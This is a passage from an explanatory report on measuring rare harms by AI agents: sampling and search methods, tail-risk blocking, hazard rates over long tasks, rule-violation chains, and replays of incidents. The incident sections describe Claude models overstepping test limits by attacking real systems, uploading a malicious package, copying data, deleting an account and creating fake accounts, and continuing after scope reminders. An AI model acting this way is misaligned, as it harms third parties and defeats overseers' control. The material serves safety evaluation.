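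Another difficulty is that, in their experiments, Lin and colleagues define the score as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe, regardless of how probable each one is. If BOA followed the deletion branch and found seven versions of it with a combined probability of 1%, the probability-weighted score would still be 0.9, but the plain fraction would fall from 2/3 to 2/9. A search that favours unsafe branches is likely to cause this distortion. However, the algorithm weights branches by probability when it combines their scores, so the published results may be less distorted than the definition suggests.

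BOA also assumes that a tool call always returns the same result. If a database query times out in one run in 50, and the agent deletes customer records only after a timeout, the search would probably get the normal result and miss the deletion.

The experiments also do not establish that searching works better than sampling, because they compare the search only with one run at temperature 0. Lin and colleagues say the search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs for most models. If the harm rate were 10%, 20 ordinary runs would include at least one harmful run 88% of the time. A fair test would give both methods the same number of tokens.

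Even if the score is not useful, engineers can read the unsafe trajectories that BOA finds and fix the cause. In a deterministic environment, the sum of these trajectories' probabilities is also a minimum for the harm rate. In the database example, this minimum is 1%. For long runs, it will usually be tiny because any exact sequence of words is very unlikely.

### Training a model so that its worst case is easier to forecast

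Schwarzer and Niekum avoid long products by giving each task a single risk score for the whole run. Their training method makes the highest score easier to forecast with Jones and colleagues' straight-line method.

Each training step splits a collection of tasks at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the highest scores in the deployment from those in the test set, then changes the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. But this error can also fall because the model becomes more dangerous. In an early version of the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore uses a task's score in training only when doing so would push that score down.

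The experiment with a multi-step agent uses a small grid, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into traps. The risk score is regret, the gap between the agent's expected result and the best possible one. Only 0.15% of layouts contained traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually had none with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three.

The special training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and the worst regret by a factor of 3.5. Training the agent just to perform better reduced the forecast error by a factor of 15, so the special training had no advantage on this measure. It did better once the researchers corrected each forecast using the errors on the training tasks, which raised its factor to 52, compared with 26 for the performance training.

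The researchers could calculate regret exactly because the grid was small and nothing in it was random. Testers would have to estimate a real agent's score from repeated runs, and the researchers did this in another version of the experiment, with 1 to 16 runs per layout. At 16 runs, the new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 29.7, compared with 10.4 for ordinary training. This result is encouraging for agents with random outcomes, but a trap in a grid is much easier to recognise than a bad decision about a customer database.

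Training against a score can also shift the harmful behavior to where the score doesn't measure it. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. The original version leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained version did not leak it in any of the replies they checked.

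A less intrusive version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, improved forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic user prompts. In every version, the forecast concerns the worst task in a deployment rather than the average harm rate over all tasks.

### Blocking actions with a high tail risk

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated sampling to protect an agent while it works. At each step, the paper's system, TAS, samples several possible outputs for the chosen action and gives each one a risk score. The score combines fixed rules, such as a check for passwords or outside recipients, with a language model's rating. TAS then averages the highest scores, giving the most weight to the worst. This is a variation on expected shortfall, which weights all the worst cases equally.

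All the steps share one risk budget. If a step's tail risk is below the remaining budget, the agent may proceed. If it is above, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After about three failed attempts, TAS ends the run with a safe standard reply. Every completed step uses part of the budget, so an agent that has already taken risks can take less risk in later steps.

Suppose the database agent has used 12 of its budget of 20, leaving 8. TAS samples 20 outputs for the agent's next action. Eighteen have a cost of 0.5, and the other two have costs of 6 and 12. If these two costs have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, the tail risk is 9.6, and TAS rejects the action because this exceeds the remaining budget. The average cost is only 1.35, so a rule based on averages would have allowed it.

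Pan and colleagues tested TAS on several kinds of attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four models.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Harmful instructions in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

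When there was no attack, performance was about the same with TAS (63.6%) as without it (61.8%). On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and hardly affected the model's usefulness.

To test whether the tail measure mattered, the researchers replaced it with an average. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 then succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% against the full system and 69.8% with no defence. The altered system did worse than no defence, which suggests that something besides the choice of measure affected the result.

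These attacks succeed often, so the results are little evidence about very rare harm. If an action is catastrophic once in 1,000 times, 20 samples will miss the catastrophe 98% of the time, and no weighting of the samples can correct for that. The researchers also plotted the tail of the costs and found it much smaller with TAS, but they used the same scoring program that TAS uses to block actions, so an independent judge would be a better test. TAS may make an agent safer, but it does not estimate how often the agent will do harm.

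### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Permission to run the agent and reset its environment | About 3/p clean runs to rule out a harm rate of p | Harm that is not too rare |
| Reweighting tasks | Control over the tasks, and failures from a weaker agent | 14 to 34 times fewer runs in the 2018 tests | Harm that depends on the task |
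| Importance sampling over actions | Token probabilities from both models | Can grow exponentially with the number of altered steps | One or two known risky decisions |
| Splitting | Complete saved states and an early sign of harm | Many copies of the environment | Harm that develops in visible stages |
| BOA | Token probabilities and a resettable environment | Two to six minutes per prompt on small tests | Finding examples of harm |
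| Forecasting the worst task | A graded risk score for many tasks | Several runs per task if outcomes vary | Comparing the worst cases of similar tasks |
| TAS | Control of the scaffold | Several samples at every step | Reducing harm during use |

An outside evaluator who can only run the agent should start with naive sampling. Data from an older, weaker agent can help the evaluator devote more runs to riskier tasks, as long as every task has some chance of being selected and the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

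A developer has more options because it can read token probabilities and save the environment's state. It could use BOA to find examples of harm, then use importance sampling at the decisions that caused them. If harm develops gradually, splitting works better. In both cases, the developer should set aside part of the budget for ordinary runs, which may reveal a cause that the search missed.

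## Whether small risks per step add up over a long run

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half at 69 steps. The same calculation applies to harm. If the database agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a real customer at every step, the chance of a deletion within 2,000 steps is 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

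Each of these per-step probabilities is a hazard, meaning the probability of failure or harm at a step given that none has happened yet. Both calculations assume the hazard is the same at every step and on every task. The total risk over a long run depends heavily on whether that is true.

### Four totals from one starting hazard

Suppose instead that 1% of merging tasks carry a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step and the rest carry none. The average hazard at the first step is still 1 in 100,000. Over 2,000 steps, the agent causes harm in 86% of runs on the dangerous tasks and in none of the others, which is about 0.9% of all runs. Longer runs can't raise this above 1%, because only 1% of the tasks carry any hazard.

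All runs of one task share an unobserved multiplier on the hazard, which statisticians call frailty. Here the frailty is 100 for the dangerous tasks and 0 for the rest. Testers who pooled all the tasks would see the average hazard fall from 1 in 100,000 at the first step to about 1 in 730,000 after 2,000 steps. The average falls even though each task's hazard stays constant, because most runs on the dangerous tasks have already caused harm and dropped out of the count.

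Mistakes can raise the total risk instead. Suppose every task starts with a hazard of 1 in 100,000, but at each step the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a wrong matching rule in its notes. The hazard rises to 1 in 1,000 while the agent relies on that rule. The table compares an agent that never corrects its notes with one that corrects them after about ten steps.

| Steps | Same hazard on every task | All the risk in 1% of tasks | Notes never corrected | Notes corrected after about ten steps |
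|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 18% |

Recovery also changes the first calculation. If the agent repairs nine out of ten wrong steps, the risk of failure per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of success doesn't fall below one half until step 693. Recovery does less to prevent harm, because the agent may be able to fix its notes but can't take back an email to a customer.

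### Time horizons and the half-life

Most data on long tasks concern success. The main source is METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

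where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. The researchers did not have enough data to measure horizons at 95% with confidence.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the minutes a human would need rather than by the agent's steps. The paper proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per human minute, so its 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its half-life, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

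The model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, while a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. METR's sample of failed runs suggests that recovery was already improving. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's o1, although o1 was failing at harder tasks.

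Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People completed about half of the tasks rated at an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 6% of tasks rated at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in the post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has the form exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

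The table shows what these values mean for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k makes long tasks look more achievable and short ones less reliable. METR's original curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. Extrapolating either curve to events that happen once in 10,000 runs would be far less reliable.

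### Falling hazards or mixed tasks

Ord's 2025 paper had already noted a problem with this kind of evidence in a footnote. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average hazard across all tasks will appear to fall even if each task's hazard is constant. The same thing happens in the database example, where the dangerous tasks drop out of the count.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if β is at most 1, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards that differ from one another. β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR's four- to sixfold gap meets that condition. More generally, tasks with different frailties can produce the same curve with any within-task k from β upwards, including values above 1, where the hazard rises. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed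 difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the values that changed Ord's mind.

Repeated runs of the same task help tell these explanations apart, while more tasks with one run each would not, because all the explanations fit the same curve however precisely it is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. This happened in 83% of METR's sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes humans, and runs were otherwise independent.

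The expected figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. On a task with a 50% chance of success, eight independent runs would all agree less than 1% of the time. The extra agreement means that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a given agent. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give less weight to repeated runs of one task, much as a design-effect adjustment does.

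They also found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. The risk per minute of human working time therefore isn't fixed, which is another problem for the assumption of a constant hazard per minute.

### How two runs can separate the explanations

Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate k. Let Z be a task's frailty, so that a run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs are independent given the task, they both succeed with probability

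exp(−2Z(t/s)^k)

This is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The pass^2 curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted by that factor, and the size of the shift gives k. Suppose β is 0.8 and the agent completes half of one-hour tasks:

| Within-task k | Hazard | Shift in task length | Chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed |
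|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.4 times | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 1.4 times | 43% |

More agreement across reruns points to a rising hazard because strong agreement means tasks differ a lot. Those differences alone would make average success fall off slowly with length, so the hazard within each task has to rise to match the observed decline.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. If METR launched several runs together and a server fault spoiled them all, their matching results would look like a difference between tasks. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches.

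### The same steps in a longer task

Even a good estimate of k describes what happens during a task only if the prefix assumption holds, meaning that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. A dataset that records only final success can't confirm this, because longer tasks may be harder from the start. In the database example, the first 100 merges might be riskier in a job with 2,000 entries than in a job with 100.

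Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to calculate a chain of values. At each step it multiplied the previous value by a number from one list and added a number from the other. The short task was the first half of the long one, so Zhao could compare accuracy on identical steps. Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model ran each chain eight times at each length.

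| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Second, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Second, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

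The prefix assumption, that a model's success rate on the first steps doesn't depend on how many steps follow, failed every time. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when there were 24 steps in total, and in 573 of 800 when there were 48.

For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell mainly because the lists in the prompt were longer, even though they added only 144 tokens, far fewer than people usually mean by a long context. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more values also seemed to matter. In the third experiment, which included sums that did not depend on one another, accuracy on the shared sums also fell, by 3.6 points. Longer tasks can therefore be harder even when one wrong answer can't cause another.

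A separate check compared the two halves of the long runs. If risk built up at a constant rate, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the first experiment, the measured chance was 49.5 percentage points lower. Errors therefore built up faster in the second half, at least for some chains, and this result does not depend on the prefix assumption. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

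This suggests that splitting a long job into short ones, and checking each result before starting the next, could help. But the experiments used two fairly small open models on arithmetic, and neither was acting as an agent.

### METR's data with repeated runs

Zhao also applied the pass^2 method to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The second includes newer models such as GPT-5.2, whose 50% horizon Zhao puts at about 17 hours. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard within tasks.

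Some results pointed to a rising risk per step. In the older release, when Zhao used pairs from different batches, the 95% intervals for k were entirely above 1 for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, this was true of three of the five strong models with enough data. One of these was GPT-5, with an estimated k of 2.2 and an interval from 1.2 to 4.4. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that independently found values above 1 in METR's data.

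The result is not very robust. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release that METR had successfully timed people on, leaving out those with expert estimates, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely above 1. A modest correlation between runs could also overturn the result.

The estimates describe hazards within a task only if the prefix assumption holds. The arithmetic experiments suggest that it could fail when longer tasks have harder early steps, which makes k look larger. A k of 2.2 may mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents throughout.

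Ord was right to stop using a constant hazard to predict average success on METR's tasks. But it doesn't follow that an agent becomes more reliable as it gets further into a task. Someone who supervised an agent less closely after a good first hour would be relying on an effect nobody has established.

### Early mistakes that agents keep

Another way to study compounding is to read failed runs and find the first mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were question answering. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the fault that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

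In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway, and in 41 no agent mentioned it. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs. Some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. The agents often changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

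These are examples of the uncorrected notes in the first table, but we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded. The faults occur early in the runs, but this doesn't show that the hazard falls later. A mistake can make a run longer, which moves the mistake closer to the start as a share of the run's length.

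Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. If it had given up after ten turns, the same mistake would have come much later relative to the length of the run.

The labels are also uncertain because no human checked the annotations. Claude placed the fault within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but the human label marks something slightly different: the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model provider's content filter also cut short 26 of 58 runs in one part of the larger collection, and in 25 of these the scaffold printed a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone studying hazards would have to count such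 crashes separately.

### Does every agent eventually break a rule?

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) study violations directly in *SAFETYDRIFT*. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, for 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. After each step, they assigned the run a risk level based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. If the agent had read sensitive data and then sent it over the network in a way that couldn't be undone, the run had reached the highest level, "violated".

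They model movement between levels as an absorbing Markov chain. The probabilities for the next step depend only on the current level, and a run can't leave an absorbing level. The table gives the estimated probabilities for one step.

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
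| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities after two steps, and further multiplications give those for longer runs. At the critical level, the chance of avoiding a violation for n steps is 0.93ⁿ, which is 70% after five steps and 3% after 50.

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs indefinitely without supervision. This is certain in their model only because the risk level never goes down, every level below "violated" can lead to a higher one, and there is no level for a run that has finished safely. If an agent at the critical level also had a 10% chance of finishing safely at each step, it would cause a violation in 7/17 of cases, or 41%.

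The recorded runs did end, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation. The differences between kinds of task were enormous:

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A single chain for all four kinds of task hides this. In it, the chance of a violation within five steps is 46% from the mild level but 30% from the critical level. The critical level looks safer because most runs at the mild level came from communication tasks. This is another example of frailty, which Dhodapkar and Pishori deal with by fitting a separate chain for each kind of task.

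They use these chains in a monitor that warns of violations in advance. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of clean runs. However, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what happened in the run, would do about as well. Across all 357 runs, it would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 clean runs (11.7%). The monitor may therefore have mostly learned which tasks are risky, the same problem that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in failure detectors.

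The violation rates are probably also too high. The labels depend on which tools the agent used, so an agent that read a confidential file and then emailed a summary with the confidential details properly removed would count as having leaked data. That could explain some of the 100% rate for communication tasks.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* gives a more careful condition for eventual harm, based on opportunities to break a rule rather than steps. Harm is certain over an endless run if the hazard at each opportunity is at least its own minimum, whatever happened earlier in the run, and those minimums add up to infinity. For example, if the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of avoiding harm through n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which falls toward zero. A hazard above zero at every opportunity is not enough. If the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of avoiding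 harm never falls below one half.

No finite set of runs can show which of these patterns continues forever. For a real agent, the useful quantity is the chance of harm within the longest run its users will allow.

### When success includes the harm

The same paper also measured how an old safety rule loses its effect. In one example, a user tells an agent to ask before it deletes any email, then returns to the task after a long, harmless conversation. Across 103 scenarios with five repetitions each, GPT-5.5 completed the task while breaking the rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only far back in a long history. The rate was 1.0% both when the user repeated the rule after an equally long history and when the history was short.

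GPT-5.5 therefore became less safe here when it had to recall an old rule by itself, not because of length alone. Restating the rule removed most of the increase in risk, so this kind of risk need not keep building up. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse. Even with the rule restated, its rate rose from zero after a short history to 17.5% after a long one.

All of these violations occurred in runs that completed the task. A higher success rate can even come with more harm. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, using long tasks that an agent can't finish without breaking a documented rule, so a safe agent would fail them. Making agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. Violations were less common when the user engaged critically with the agent's work, but stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with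 everything or trusted the agent to work alone.

Opportunities for harm also come at different steps from opportunities for failure. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner took 98 actions, but only the new name and the misdirected message changed anything outside its own working state. Multiplying a per-step hazard by 98 would give a poor estimate of the risk from those two actions. Of the 95 annotated failed runs, 92 never touched a shared or outside system, so they contain almost no information about how often mistakes cause damage.

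Failure curves can still suggest what to look for, such as mistakes that agents don't correct or tasks that are much harder than others. But researchers have to estimate the risk of harm per step from runs in which harm was possible and someone checked for it. Earlier misconduct might also make later misconduct more likely. Researchers can test for this momentum effect by restarting real incidents partway through.

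Short tests can understate the risk of a long run. Suppose the company runs its agent 300 times for 100 steps each and sees no deletions. It could treat this as 30,000 clean steps, put the upper limit on the hazard at 1 in 10,000 per step, and calculate a limit of 18% for a run of 2,000 steps. But if the agent never corrects its notes, as in the first table, the true risk over 2,000 steps is 60%, and the short test would still find no deletions almost one time in five.

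The company could instead prepare two versions of the same merging job, one with 200 customer entries and one with those 200 followed by 1,800 more. It would run both many times and record each deletion, the step where it happened and the number of earlier chances to delete. More deletions among the first 200 entries in the longer job than in the shorter one would mean that short tests understate the risk. If the deletions kept occurring in the same few jobs, the total risk across all jobs would level off, and the company could keep the agent away from those jobs. With a harm rate near 1 in 10,000, this comparison would take far too many runs, so the company would have to count a more common warning sign, such as the agent deciding to match customers by surname and postcode.

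## Rerunning real incidents from the middle

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real outside systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model hacks a fictional company to find hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the test machine shut down, attacked unrelated systems nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, copied its user data and deleted a user's account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into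 a third party's system after failing to abort a task that it had accidentally made impossible.

Opus 4.7 repeated one mistake, attacking the same company in four separate runs. The other three incidents are single runs, so they can't show how often the model would repeat the behavior. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and full reruns with the same open connection could have repeated the damage. The researchers instead used branch resampling on the first three incidents. They had found the fourth too recently to study it in the same depth.

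### Cutting a recording and editing it

Branch resampling from an unedited recording estimates the probability of harm after the point where the researchers cut it. They can also edit something before the cut, such as a line in a tool's output, and compare the results with those from the unedited recording. The difference estimates the effect of that one change, which an observer of the original run could only guess at.

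Some of Anthropic's tests sampled only the next turn, and others sampled several. In the longer tests, a Claude model simulated the tool outputs, so no action reached a real system. A language model then graded each continuation. The researchers trust comparisons between two versions more than the absolute rates, because a slightly too strict or too lenient grader affects both versions similarly.

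### A stop that rarely happened again

In the recorded run, the internal research model recognised a real company at action 1,238, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. Anthropic restarted the run from that point many times and let it continue for up to ten actions each time. The model stopped the attack in only 5.5% of these continuations, so the recording alone is misleadingly reassuring.

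The researchers leave open what would have happened after ten actions, which depends on how strongly the model's decisions are correlated over time. Suppose the chance of stopping is 5.5% in every window of ten actions and the windows are independent. The chance of continuing through 40 windows is 0.945⁴⁰, or about 10%, so about 90% of continuations would stop within 400 actions. With full correlation, a continuation that didn't stop in the first window would never stop, so the figure would stay at 5.5%. The middle column of the table shows an invented case between the two, in which one continuation in ten has a 55% chance of stopping in each window and the others never stop.

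| Further actions | Independent windows | One continuation in ten can stop | Full correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 25% | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 400 | 90% | 10% | 5.5% |

The middle column levels off for the same reason that the hazard of a mixed group of tasks does. Longer continuations, even of only 50 actions, would help to choose between the columns. Among 100 such continuations, about 25 would stop if the windows were independent, compared with ten or fewer in the other two cases.

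The model probably stopped by luck in the recorded run. It was lucky to stop at all if the windows are fully correlated, but lucky only to stop so soon if they are independent. The researchers chose this restart point because the model had stopped there, and even a model that was bound to stop eventually would look lucky at whichever action it stopped. Under either assumption, the result rules out the most natural reading of the recording, that this model reliably stops once it has seen a real company's name. An average delay of a hundred or more actions is also a long time for an attack on a real company to continue.

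The researchers edited the recording and found what the rare stops depended on. In some versions, they changed details to make the company look fictitious. In others, they wrote the first words of the model's next thought and let the model continue.

| Change to the recording | Attack stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Thought begins by calling the environment simulated | 0% |
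| Thought begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Thought begins by calling the environment real | 100% |

The neutral statement is the fairest comparison for the other two opening thoughts, since writing any words for the model may change what it does. If the grader often mistook a continuing attack for a stop, it would have reported some stops in the two versions where it found none, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the 5.5%.

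Once the model had concluded in its reasoning that the environment was real, it acted on that conclusion every time. But when Anthropic replayed an earlier stretch of the run, in which the model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was a simulation. A separate copy of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, classed 66% of them as signs of a real system, compared with only 31% for the model in the original run.

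The researchers also replaced the mixed evidence with evidence that pointed clearly to the real internet. The model then never attacked the real targets, but in every replay it looked for simulated ones instead of giving up. It worked better to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. With that instruction, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. When the researchers restarted it from a later point, while it was weighing whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The Opus 4.6 incident might also have ended early if the abort command had worked, because that model tried to abort its task eight times.

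### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the actions

Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from two points before the upload, one while the model was exploring what it could reach and one as it was about to commit to its plan. At the second point, the researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. At the first point, the model went on to act outside its test environment in between 74% and 89% of continuations, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a simulation or neither.

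With a more explicit edit, in which a tool's output identified the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of these continuations, it still searched for a simulated place to upload the package.

Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, but it assumed that it had permission. In the unedited recording, it acted against the company's site in about 69% of continuations, including those where it only read data. Adding a registration record for a long-established business left this almost unchanged at 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and the model only read data in nearly all of those continuations. A firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. The published percentages fit 48 continuations per version, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6%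 on the true rate for the last version.

A single recording would not have revealed this difference between the models. Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it lacked permission, while the research model's behavior depended on whether the company was real. Better labelling of test systems might therefore have prevented one incident but not another.

### The momentum effect

The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 kept going largely because it had already started. To test this, they restarted its run near several harmful actions and inserted a user message which said that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns stood between this reminder and the point where it had to act:

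| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Most of the drop comes after a single turn, so the length of the text in between is unlikely to be the main cause.

The turns between the reminder and the restart seem to come from the original recording, where no reminder existed, so the model saw a history in which it had ignored an instruction to stay in scope three times. Few live runs would ever reach such a history, because the model would usually have stopped at the first of those turns. The 40% therefore shows how quickly a model's own recent actions can outweigh an instruction it would otherwise obey, not how often a reminder works in live runs. This is a reason to have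 the scaffold repeat the scope just before each risky action. Restating an old rule also helped in the email example.

Momentum also complicates every other result from branch resampling. A continuation starts with everything before the cut, including the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may cause some of the harm that follows. A high rate of harm after a restart late in an attack is therefore weak evidence about how the model would behave in a fresh run.

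### An incident with a known number of full runs

A separate incident allows a comparison between restarts and full runs. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on capture-the-flag exercises with internet access deliberately enabled. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's open-source project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be approved.

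UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate from the start of the task was therefore 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The attack on the project's maintainer occurred in only one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 2%.

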